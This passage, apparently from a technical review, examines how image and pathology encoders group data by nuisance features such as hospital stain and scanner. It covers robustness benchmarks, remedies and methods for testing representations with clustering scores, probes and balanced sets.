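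Some of the neighbours that share a patch's centre and cancer type may come from the same slide. Each patch shares its patient, stain and scan with nine others from its slide. De Jong and colleagues do not mention excluding these from the neighbours, or keeping them together when they split the data for cross-validation. In a random five-way split, about seven of the nine would be in the training set, and recognising the slide would then be enough to predict both the centre and the cancer type.

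This could raise both probe accuracies, but it would not by itself explain why the centre was so much easier to predict. It may help explain why the encoders best at predicting cancer type were usually also best at predicting the centre. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer type depends on features of the centre. However, the centre alone is little help in predicting cancer type, because the best guess from it would be right 25% of the time, no more often than always answering "breast".

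The result for same-centre confounders doesn't have this problem. Every patch on a slide has the same cancer type, so a neighbour with the wrong type must come from a different slide. The 95% figure is therefore the study's best evidence that Phikon-v2 groups patches by centre, although it covers only misclassified patches of two cancer types.

De Jong and colleagues found that patches which the nearest-neighbour method often misclassified because of their medical centre were also harder for logistic regression, a linear classifier that learns which features to use. This suggests that the centre can still cause errors when a classifier learns which features to use. However, patches with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for any classifier, which could also explain the result.

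### PathoROB and its revised index

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues developed this work into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. They describe it in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, which appeared in *Nature Communications* on 11 June 2026, according to BIFOLD.

The revised index leaves out neighbours that share both properties or neither. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula:

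RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but another centre, and OS is the number with another class but the same centre, both summed over all patches. PathoROB also excludes patches from the same slide. The index runs from 0, where the centre dominates, to 1, where biology dominates. In the example with 50 neighbours, it is 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, instead of 0.875.

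For the same set of neighbours, the old index is below 1 exactly when the new one is below 0.5, so both always rank the two influences in the same order. The new index shows the imbalance more clearly, but it can still give the same score when both signals are strong as when both are absent. A random representation would score 0.5 on de Jong and colleagues' dataset but 0.8 on one with two equally common classes spread evenly over five centres, so a given score can mean different things on different datasets.

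*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises PathoROB's main results. The 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Encoders trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the signature by adjusting the images to a common stain and then correcting the representations for differences between centres. Accuracy still dropped across centres when they combined the two methods.

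Some people who measure robustness have commercial ties. De Jong did the 2025 study independently, between working at Kaiko, which has trained pathology encoders, and joining Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops AI for pathology. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* (2026) names Aignostics as a partner in PathoROB. Developers also compete on robustness. *Atlas 2* (2026) introduces three encoders for clinical use and reports that they are the most robust of those it compares. PathoROB's data and code are public, so outsiders can check such claims.

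### How many patches the score depends on

Grisi and colleagues re-measured 20 pathology encoders and found a weakness in PathoROB's new index. For each encoder, PathoROB finds the number of neighbours that works best for recognising the biological class, then uses the median across encoders. For Camelyon, where the classes are tumour and normal tissue, that number is 11. The 11 nearest neighbours usually share both class and centre with the patch, so they don't show which matters more. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of the 20,400 patches had even one neighbour among these 11 that counted towards the score. The first such neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest.

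Their alternative, CRoMa, searches as far as necessary. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches of each informative kind and compares their average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a patch lies at an average distance of 0.2 from patches of the same class from other centres, and 0.3 from patches of the other class from the same centre, its margin is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.2. A negative margin means that centre affects distances around that patch more than class does.

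The table shows results on Camelyon. The first two columns give the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Centre | Index | Median margin | Margin zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
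| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2 | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Hibou-L recognised tumours about as well as CONCH, although nearly all patches in its embedding space were grouped more by hospital than by tissue class. A patch's closest neighbours mostly came from the same hospital and had the same class, so classifying the patch by those neighbours gave the right answer. A patch from a new hospital would have no neighbours from its own hospital.

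The DINOv2 model in the table, trained on ordinary photographs, was slightly worse at recognising tumours than the 20 pathology encoders, but it had a higher index than 12 of them. Training on tissue images may therefore strengthen the hospital signature as well as the biological signal.

CRoMa and the index ranked all the encoders similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. CRoMa's main advantage is that it scores every patch, so it can find weak spots that an average hides. Even the best encoders had patches around which the centre dominated.

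### From patches to whole-slide diagnosis

To test whether the signature harms a classifier, Grisi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on sets of patches in which class and centre were increasingly correlated. Encoders with a higher median margin lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three datasets when the test patches came from centres in the training sets, and between 0.64 and 0.85 when they came from other centres. PathoROB's index predicted the losses at the training centres about as well as CRoMa did.

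A diagnosis usually concerns a whole slide, which may contain thousands of patches. A second network, the aggregator, combines the patch representations into one prediction, and it could learn to ignore the signature. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six encoders, two aggregators and four datasets, each with two classes and slides from two centres. The study kept the number of training slides fixed and raised the correlation between class and centre in five steps, from Cramér's V = 0 to V = 1. The test slides had no such correlation.

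Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, so the signature can affect the diagnosis of whole slides. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the range of V, for one of the aggregators, which weights patches by importance. Guessing would give 50%.

| Encoder | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| KEEP | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% |
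| Virchow2 | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| UNI2 | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| Kaiko | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% |

These averages mix robustness with general ability. KEEP's low score on lymph nodes, for example, could mean that it performs poorly on the task even without a correlation. On the breast slides, CONCH and KEEP stayed accurate even when the correlation was strong, while most other combinations of encoder and aggregator got much worse.

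CONCH and KEEP both learned from images with captions, which is surprising because image-text models were the most sensitive to camera and compression traces in ordinary photographs. But captions are not enough to prevent hospital signatures. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight encoders on 621 skin slides from two Spanish hospitals. On a score that is near 0 when the hospitals overlap and near 1 when they are well separated, KEEP got 0.028 but PLIP, which also learned from images with text, collected from Twitter, got 0.686.

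Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction from genetics that removes each centre's typical shift and scale from the representations. It lowered the average score in 34 of 48 cases and raised it in 14. The largest gain was 7.8 points, for CONCH on lymph nodes with the other aggregator, and the largest loss was 8.5 points, for KEEP on breast slides. The losses may have the same cause as the distortions from concept erasure, since class and centre were correlated in most of the training sets.

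### Fine-tuning the encoder

Filiot and colleagues instead fine-tuned ten encoders, including AquaViT, which was developed by Waiv, the company where they work. Every encoder improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon rose from 0.48 to only 0.63, while the other nine all ended above 0.8.

The change in Phikon-v2 was especially clear on Camelyon, whose centres were not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, k-means clusters matched the centres with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 but did not match the tumour labels (0.00). Afterwards, the index was 0.01 for centres and 0.67 for tumour labels.

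Waiv has released two of the fine-tuned encoders but not the method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* notes that, as of September 2026, the Waiv preprint specified neither the training data nor the objective, and presents SPECTRA, an open alternative from Sophont, the company that developed the OpenMidnight encoder.

SPECTRA trains an encoder on a public dataset in which the same tissue appears with 13 stains and on seven scanners. The encoder receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the patch from the same location among 900 with another combination. All 900 share a stain and scanner, so the encoder can find the match only by comparing the tissue. Training changes the encoder only through small added sets of weights, equal to less than 5% of its size.

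The table compares the average PathoROB index before and after fine-tuning for the five encoders that both teams used.

| Encoder | Before | After, Waiv | After, SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The Sophont team used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so its scores on that benchmark are somewhat optimistic. Other tests provide a better check. SPECTRA raised the average scores for predicting gene activity from tissue images and for classifying slides in all seven encoders it was applied to. But accuracy on one set of TCGA patches fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The experiments do not show whether the encoders lost a shortcut that had helped them on TCGA or useful biological information.

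*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small add-on, using strong augmentations, and reports fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features.

### Where the signature did little harm

The large gains in robustness brought only small gains on practical tasks. Filiot and colleagues calculated their reported 43% improvement in performance from the encoders' rankings, not their scores. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. On the slide-level tasks, Phikon-v2 gained only 1.7 points, although its robustness index rose by 0.34. Either the hospital signature had done little harm on these tasks, or the tests rarely separated hospital from disease and so could not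 reveal the harm.

A trained aggregator can also compensate for some of the bias. Meseguer and colleagues compared one with a simpler classifier that labels each slide by comparing it with the average representation of each class. With an encoder called GPFM, the simple classifier reached 62.1% accuracy and the trained aggregator 80.9%. Across the eight encoders, both methods tended to be less accurate when representations clustered more strongly by hospital. This clustering explained 43% of the variation in accuracy for the simple classifier and 35% for the aggregator. The difference between 43% and 35% is small for so few encoders, and an aggregator may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to hospitals.

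*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* provides more direct evidence from controlled changes of stain and scanner for slides of soft-tissue tumours. Of the seven models tested, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN in particular were encouragingly robust, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. Adding such slides is much easier than retraining an encoder, but a laboratory first has to produce them.

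A model's probabilities can also change while its accuracy stays stable. The SPECTRA paper cites a study in which researchers scanned the same slides on different scanners. The models ranked cases about equally well, but the probabilities they assigned shifted with the scanner. If a hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is above a fixed threshold, changing the scanner could change who receives treatment.

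## What causes these groupings, compared across the cases

A hospital's stain, a printed logo and the background of a video each gave a model an easy way to do well at its training task. In the anomaly detectors, by contrast, noise added to the distances they computed.

| Nuisance feature | Training method | What made it useful | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed marks on chest X-rays | Matching images with captions | Lettering helps to match an image with its caption | None on the X-rays |
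| Logos and written words | Matching images with captions | Captions repeat words in the image | Removing feature maps; filtering the training data |
| People holding fish | Matching views, or images with captions | A person often appears in both crops; faces may help to match captions | None |
| Colour | Predicting the model's own clusters | Colour gives even groups that are easy to predict | Edge filters |
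| Source or language of a text | Contrastive training on text | Few training pairs link different sources | Linear erasure |
| Image noise | Distance to flawless products | Noise adds to the distance all over the image | Blurring the input |
| Fixed video background | Predicting the next frame's representation | Something that never changes is easy to predict | Predicting differences between frames |
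| Camera and compression traces | Learning from labels or captions | Traces correlate with subjects | Augmentation; an added linear layer |
| Hospital signature | Mostly matching views of tissue | Views of a patch share its stain and scanner | Fine-tuning on tissue with varied stains |

The evidence for the explanations in the third column is uneven. Researchers tested the explanations for repeated words, fixed backgrounds and camera traces by changing the training data. The explanation for people in fish photographs is based on how cropping works, and the one for hospital signatures is inferred from how the encoders are trained.

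### Data or training method

In their abstract, Kauffmann and colleagues call inductive biases, the preferences a learning method brings to any data, a primary source of Clever Hans effects. In their discussion, they write that the effects arise less from the data than from these biases. They make a weaker claim in their results, where they say the method plays an important role "in addition to inhomogeneities in the unsupervised data". In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead trace encoders' sensitivity to cameras and compression back to correlations in the training data.

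Kauffmann and colleagues gave several trained encoders the same test images, so any difference in response must come from how each encoder was made. The logo comparison doesn't show whether the objective or the training images caused the difference, because CLIP differs from SimCLR and Barlow Twins in both. In the fish comparison, the training images can't explain the difference. The standard versions of SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded more to the people than the network trained with labels did, even though all three learned from the same ImageNet photographs, which included people.

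The anomaly detectors also support the claim about method. Both used the same flawless photographs and underwent the same change in resizing, but their scores fell most on different products. The F1 score of D2Neighbors fell from 0.93 to 0.67 on wood and from 0.93 to 0.85 on toothbrushes. PatchCore's fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 on wood, but from 0.89 to 0.64 on toothbrushes. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that PatchCore's pretrained network no longer picked up thin, bent bristles once antialiasing had softened them.

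Stojnić and colleagues kept the training method fixed and altered the data, which let them show that a correlation causes sensitivity in networks trained with labels and with captions. When they compressed every ImageNet image at a randomly chosen JPEG setting, which removed any link between compression and class, a probe on the trained network could identify the setting only slightly better than chance. The probe did better on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, so even ImageNet's weak natural correlation may have an effect. However, random compression also works somewhat like an augmentation, because every class then appears at every quality level, and this could also explain the difference.

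Linking all the images in some classes to a compression setting generally had a stronger effect than linking the same overall share of images spread evenly across all classes. A collection in which a few classes each come from a single source may therefore be at greater risk than we would expect from its average correlation.

Stojnić and colleagues did not alter the data for any method that matches augmented views, so their result may not extend to SimCLR or DINO. They also kept ordinary ImageNet and changed only the augmentations. Removing any of the standard augmentations often increased sensitivity, which shows that the method matters too.

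### Why both can be right

Whether a correlation in the data is useful depends on what the model has to predict. A camera trace helps to predict a label or caption only if it is correlated with the subject, but it can help to match two views even without that correlation.

Chen, Luo and Li added digits to ImageNet photographs in an experiment that varied both the data and the training method. More digits harmed SimCLR's recognition of objects but barely affected the network trained with labels. The data supplied the cue to both networks, and the training objective determined whether each network used it.

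Augmentation determines which cues remain available to the encoder. Cropping, blur and colour changes disturb corner logos and compression traces but leave a person in the middle of the photograph recognisable. The same training can therefore make an encoder robust to one nuisance feature and dependent on another.

Many pathology encoders group tissue by hospital, even though they are trained with methods from the same family as DINOv2's. Their training images are much more alike than ordinary photographs, so differences in stain and scanner are probably more useful for distinguishing them. The comparison with DINOv2 is loose, because the developers may have changed the augmentations as well as the images.

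### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Ideally, an encoder would put each underlying property of an image in a separate entry of the representation, so that a user could keep the information about disease and discard the information about the hospital. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee disentanglement without assumptions about both the model and the data.

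Their theorem concerns images generated by two or more independent properties z₁, …, z_d, whose joint density is the product

p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ)

For infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere).

For example, let z₁ be the severity of a disease and z₂ the darkness of the stain, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

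u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and have the same distribution as z₁ and z₂. A slide with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 has u ≈ 1.41 and v = 0. Changing only the stain, to z₂ = −1, changes both entries, to u = 0 and v ≈ 1.41. The same images could have come from z₁ and z₂ or from u and v, so unlabelled slides cannot show which pair is the real one, however many there are.

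This result does not extend to nearest neighbours, because replacing z₁ and z₂ with u and v is a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged. However, a similar argument applies to neighbours when the features are rescaled, since rescaling can change distances. The representations (3z₁, z₂) and (z₁, 3z₂) both describe every slide completely, but distances depend mostly on disease in the first and mostly on stain in the second. Nothing in the slides indicates which of these a user wants.

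The theorem does not cover correlated properties, and in practice properties such as disease and hospital are often correlated. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold in that case. The theorem also does not rule out success, because every real method has built-in biases that may happen to suit the data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets, using six methods. The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. No score computed without labels reliably identified the good models. The models were small and the images simple, so the percentages may not apply to modern encoders. However, the need for labels to choose among models follows from the same ambiguity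 as the theorem.

### When augmentations separate content from style

Augmentations can supply some of the missing assumptions. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues divide the properties behind an image into content, which augmentation never changes, and style, which it may change. Style can depend on content.

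They prove that a model can isolate content in three settings. One uses a model that generates both views and matches their true distribution. Another uses an encoder that loses no information, trained to make its first n_c outputs agree across views, where n_c is the number of content properties. The setting closest to SimCLR has an ordinary encoder g with n_c outputs between 0 and 1, which minimises

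E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are two views, and H is entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. With enough comparison images, the contrastive loss approximates this objective.

The proof first constructs an encoder that depends only on content and spreads it evenly over the output space. Its outputs agree perfectly across views and have the highest possible entropy, so no encoder can have a lower loss. Any other encoder with the same loss must also give outputs that match across views and fill the space evenly. If it used style, some change of style would alter its output, and the views would no longer match. If it lost part of the content, its outputs could not fill the space evenly. The encoder must therefore keep all of the content and nothing else, though possibly in a distorted form.

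| What the theorem assumes | Whether practice meets it |
|---|---|
| Augmentation never changes the content | Often not, since a crop can cut out the fish |
| Every style property sometimes changes, and properties that change together can vary freely near their current values | Often not, since one operation can change several properties in a fixed relation |
| All properties are continuous | Not for object class, and often not for diagnosis |
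| The image determines all of its properties | Not if something is hidden or cropped out |
| The encoder has as many outputs as there are content properties | Nobody knows this number for real images |
| Training reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited data | Only approximately |

An augmentation can vary every style property and still let an encoder learn which hospital a slide came from. Suppose slides from hospital A have a nuclear darkness of 0.7 and a background darkness of 0.2, while slides from hospital B have values of 0.6 and 0.3. If the augmentation adds the same random amount to both values, the difference between them stays at 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. An encoder can use this difference to match views and, in doing so, learn the hospital. Changing the two values independently would remove the clue.

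The theorem also assumes that one process produces both views, so it doesn't directly cover CLIP, which matches images with text. Where the theorem does apply, it treats whatever the augmentations leave unchanged as content and guarantees that the encoder keeps it. That includes a watermark present in every view, which is why von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in medical imaging.

One study tested several augmentations on computer-generated scenes, each containing one of seven objects. For comparison, it also changed the scenes' properties directly and rendered them again. The table shows how often a linear classifier recognised the object from the resulting representations.

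| Augmentation | Applied to the image | Matching change made in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 100% |
| Small crops | 14% | 100% |
| Rotation | 33% | 100% |
| Small crops with colour distortion | 100% | 100% |

With small crops alone, the classifier did no better than chance, although the representation captured the background colour perfectly. The object's class stayed the same across views in every test, so it would count as content under the theorem's definition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that editing an image introduces variation that no real scene would have, and that the encoder may use whatever this variation leaves unchanged instead of the class.

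Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem seems to conflict with the proof by Robinson and colleagues that an encoder can reach the lowest contrastive loss while suppressing a feature. The size of the encoder's output explains much of the difference. In Robinson and colleagues' model, a single feature can fill the whole output space, so the encoder doesn't need the others. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the encoder exactly enough outputs for all the content. When they used fewer outputs in a simulation, the encoder kept only a mixture of the content, and when they used more, it also encoded some style.

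A representation that isolates content can still predict style if style depends on content. In simulations with the right number of outputs, the representation explained at least 98% of the variation in content. It explained only 7% of the variation in style when all properties were independent, but 80% in the most complex case, where style partly depended on content. Similarly, if a disease is more common at one hospital, a representation of the disease alone helps predict the hospital.

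### Views that share only what the task needs

The theorem takes the augmentations as given. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (2020), Tian and colleagues ask which views a user should choose. Their InfoMin principle selects views v₁ and v₂ that share as little information as possible but each keep everything the image x says about the label y:

minimise I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

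Suppose an X-ray carries one bit about the diagnosis and an independent bit about the hospital. Two views share two bits if each shows both the diagnosis and the hospital. Hiding the hospital in one view leaves the diagnosis as the only shared bit, so these views are optimal for a doctor. An engineer looking for a faulty scanner would want to hide the diagnosis instead.

The guarantee that such views lead to an optimal representation also requires the encoder to be sufficient and minimal. *Information-guided pixel augmentation for pixel-wise contrastive learning* (2022) explains that a sufficient encoder keeps all the information the contrastive task requires, and a minimal one discards the rest. Real encoders are not always minimal, since they can use spare outputs to encode style.

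*Evolution Is All You Need* (2020) points out that choosing the views also requires labels and knowledge of the task. Tian and colleagues therefore offer a semi-supervised way to learn views for a known task. When the task is unknown, researchers can only strengthen the augmentations and hope to remove more nuisance information than useful information.

Labels do not solve the problem if they are perfectly correlated with a nuisance feature, as they nearly were in the merged X-ray collection. If every ill patient came from hospital A and every healthy one from hospital B, views that showed only the hospital would satisfy the InfoMin condition just as well as views that showed only the disease.

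*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) objects that an encoder can rely too heavily on what its views share and lose information that another task needs, and it proposes keeping more information about the original input. This makes sense for a general-purpose encoder, but some of the extra information may be the nuisance feature that the augmentations were meant to remove. InfoMin gives better guidance when there is a single known task.

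### What the remedies need and what they discard

All the remedies add information that the unlabelled data lacked, usually about which feature to ignore.

| Remedy | What the user must know or have | What needs training | What it may discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger augmentation | A change that alters the nuisance but keeps the wanted feature | The whole encoder | Colour and fine detail |
| Removing images with text | A text detector | The whole encoder | The ability to read |
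| Implicit feature modification | Nothing about the nuisance | The whole encoder | No particular feature, but gains on real images were small |
| Removing feature maps | Which maps respond to the nuisance | Only the downstream classifier | The ability to read, and other uses of those maps |
| Blurring the input | That the nuisance lies in fine detail | The detector | Fine defects |
| Linear erasure | The source of each item | Nothing, apart from fitting one matrix | Anything correlated with the source |
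| Adversarial linear layer | Images with known processing | A small added layer | Fine traces that help to detect generated images |
| Fine-tuning on matched slides | The same tissue with several stains and scanners | The encoder or small added weights | Possibly some useful biological information |
| Grouping by a written criterion | A description of the wanted groups | Nothing | Nothing permanently, since the user can change the criterion |

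Most users of a public encoder cannot retrain it, and Kauffmann and colleagues note that a known flaw can persist because retraining is expensive and new versions take time to appear. Linear erasure or an added layer is more realistic for these users. Erasure needs existing source labels. Stojnić and colleagues instead created labels by recompressing images, but this works only for a nuisance that someone can reproduce.

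When Stojnić and colleagues applied the added layer to a network whose training classes were perfectly correlated with compression, it separated two object classes that had been almost completely mixed. The network had therefore kept some information about the objects, though compression had obscured it.

Limiting the correction to a linear layer also protected the wanted features. The penalty for moving away from the original representation then had little effect on object recognition, but it was essential with a more flexible network, which could otherwise remove useful information along with the traces.

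Stojnić and colleagues point out that the layer's benefit for resizing and cameras, as well as compression, contradicts Li and colleagues' finding that reducing one shortcut can strengthen others. The disagreement may arise because the two studies involve different kinds of shortcut. Compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine pixel patterns, so one correction can weaken all three shortcuts. A watermark and a background have less in common, and a model that can no longer rely on one can still use the other.

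Matched slides come closest to what the content theorem requires, because the tissue stays the same while real stains and scanners change. They are among the hardest data to obtain, since a laboratory has to stain and scan the same tissue repeatedly. Colour augmentation takes almost no extra work, but it only imitates these changes and, as in the example of the two hospitals, may preserve a relation between colours that identifies the hospital.

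## How to test whether a representation follows the intended structure

Most of these remedies require the user to know which nuisance feature a representation follows. Finding out takes six steps: stating the intended structure, listing the nuisance features that could compete with it, measuring both in the same representation, breaking the correlation between them, changing the nuisance feature in the input, and checking the downstream task. The early steps take little work but rule out fewer explanations than the later ones.

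### Choosing the labels

The intended structure must be specific enough to label. "Similar patients" is too vague, whereas "patients with the same diagnosis" gives every X-ray a label to compare with its neighbours' labels. Labels finer than the user needs cause false alarms. For example, SCAN's score fell because it grouped different primates together, although that grouping would suit a user looking for primates.

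Candidate nuisance features come mostly from how the data was collected and processed: the hospital, scanner, photographer or publication behind each item, how it was resized and compressed, and any text or marks printed on it. File records often include these details. Tabulating each candidate against the intended labels shows whether the encoder could use it as a shortcut, but not whether it did. A candidate that correlates weakly with the labels can still matter, because an encoder trained to match two views of an image can use a mark that appears in both, even if the mark is unrelated to the image's class.

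### One clustering, two sets of labels

An invented collection of 200 X-rays shows why a test needs both kinds of label.

| | Printed text | No text |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy | 20 | 80 |

Suppose an algorithm divides the images into two groups based only on their text. If the user names each group after its most common diagnosis, the name is right for 160 of the 200 images, or 80%. This accuracy could make it seem that the algorithm had grouped the images by disease with fair success.

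The adjusted Rand index is a stricter score. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs of images on which the groups and the labels agree, because both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Random groups also agree with the labels on many pairs, so the adjusted version corrects for chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = AB/T and M = (A + B)/2

A is the number of pairs that share a group, B the number that share a label, S the number that share both, and T the total number of pairs. E is the expected value of S if the groups kept their sizes but had random members. S equals M only when groups and labels match perfectly. The index is therefore 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups, and it can fall slightly below 0.

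The 200 images form 19,900 pairs. For diagnosis, A and B are both 9,900. Each cell of 80 images contains 3,160 pairs and each cell of 20 contains 190, so S is 6,700. E is about 4,925, which gives an adjusted Rand index of 1,775/4,975, or 0.36. The plain Rand index is 0.68. For text, the adjusted index is 1.

You can't detect the shortcut from a diagnosis score of 0.36 alone, because a mediocre clustering based on the lungs can score the same. The table below adds such a clustering, which is unaffected by the text and gets the diagnosis right for 80% of the images in every cell. The balanced set has 50 images per cell.

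| Clustering | Images | Agreement with diagnosis | Index for diagnosis | Index for text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the text | Original | 80% | 0.36 | 1 |
| Follows the lungs | Original | 80% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Follows the text | Balanced | 50% | −0.005 | 1 |
| Follows the lungs | Balanced | 80% | 0.36 | −0.005 |

On the original images, the two clusterings differ only in their index for text. On the balanced images, the clustering that follows the text detects the disease no better than chance, while the other detects it as well as it did on the original images.

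The index can also wrongly suggest a problem when the number of groups differs from the number of labels. If an algorithm split the balanced set into four groups, one for each cell, every group would contain a single diagnosis, but the index for diagnosis would be only 0.50 because it penalises splitting the ill patients into two groups. Reporting purity alongside the index makes this case easy to recognise.

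### Present, or organising the space

A linear probe can give a large weight to a small entry of the representation and ignore everything else, so its success shows only that information is present. A nearest-neighbour test learns no weights and uses the distances unchanged, so it shows whether inputs that share that information lie close together.

A nearest-neighbour test and a linear probe can disagree about the same encoder. When de Jong and colleagues classified tissue patches by their three nearest neighbours in Virchow2's representation, they could predict the cancer type more accurately than the hospital, but with a linear probe they could predict the hospital more accurately. The neighbour test matters more to a user who searches for similar patches. The probe also matters to someone who plans to train a classifier, because the classifier, like the probe, can reweight the entries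 of the representation.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that a representation can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different decoder might have succeeded, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

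A more powerful probe helps with the second problem but worsens the first. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a complex probe may compute features that the original network never uses. *DirectProbe* (2021) adds that results vary with the optimiser and the starting weights. It proposes skipping the classifier and examining the regions of the representation space that each label occupies. In its tests on language data, larger distances between these regions correlated with easier learning.

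A probe may also rely on the wrong feature. In the invented X-ray collection, a probe trained to detect text could reach 80% accuracy using only the diagnosis. The user might then conclude that the representation contains the text when it contains only the diagnosis. Training and testing the probe on a balanced set prevents this mistake.

### Chance levels, class balance and duplicates

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. In the merged COVID-19 training set, 2,552 of the 2,992 X-rays came from the NIH, so a probe that always answered "NIH" would be right 85% of the time. Its class-balanced accuracy would be 50%.

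Imbalance affects neighbour tests as well. If a share pₖ of the items has label k, a random neighbour has the same label with probability

Σₖ pₖ²

For the two X-ray collections, this is 0.85² + 0.15², or about 0.75. Even if the representation were random numbers, about three-quarters of an image's neighbours would come from its own collection, on average.

Ramos and colleagues removed the imbalance by reducing every camera make to the same number of images as the smallest. With nine makes, random guessing would be 11% accurate. Every image-text model exceeded 20%, which would look like failure if the chance level were not reported with it.

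It is hard to notice when samples share a source. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* found that between 55% and 64% of a tissue patch's 50 nearest neighbours came from the same slide, compared with 11% by chance. These neighbours raise the scores for both hospital and diagnosis. All seven encoders in the benchmark were also more accurate within a slide than across slides.

If a nearest-neighbour test includes patches from the same slide, their similarity may be mistaken for an effect of the hospital or for evidence that the encoder recognises disease. PathoROB's robustness index avoids this by excluding neighbours from the same physical source, as Grisi and colleagues do. The equivalent for a probe is to keep all patches from one patient on the same side of the train-test split, as Ramos and colleagues did with photographs by the same photographer.

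Repeating the test with shuffled labels gives a chance level that reflects the real class sizes. Labels should be shuffled by whole slide or patient, because shuffling them by individual patch breaks the links within each slide, which makes the chance level too low and the result look stronger than it is.

### Breaking the correlation

Text and diagnosis go together in 160 of the 200 X-rays. The other 40 provide most of the evidence for telling the two explanations apart. Keeping 20 images from each combination of text and diagnosis gives a balanced set of 80, for which an agreement of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. To reach 50 images per combination, the user would have to find 30 more ill patients without text and 30 more healthy ones with it.

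A test of a clustering should assign each new image to the nearest existing group centre. Rerunning k-means would not test the original clustering, because a different mix of images can produce different groups.

If agreement with diagnosis falls sharply on a set balanced for diagnosis and text, while agreement with text stays high, the groups follow the text or something that accompanies it, such as the hospital if only one hospital prints text on its images. Balancing two features does not control for a third, and balancing every combination of many features quickly requires more images than are available.

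Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the text. Ill patients whose X-rays have no text might be outpatients with milder disease, whose X-rays are hard for any model to classify. If accuracy, measured separately for each combination of disease and text, is also low for healthy patients whose X-rays have text, the text becomes the more likely explanation. A second encoder that does well on the same images would show that they are not too difficult to classify.

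### Changing the nuisance in the input

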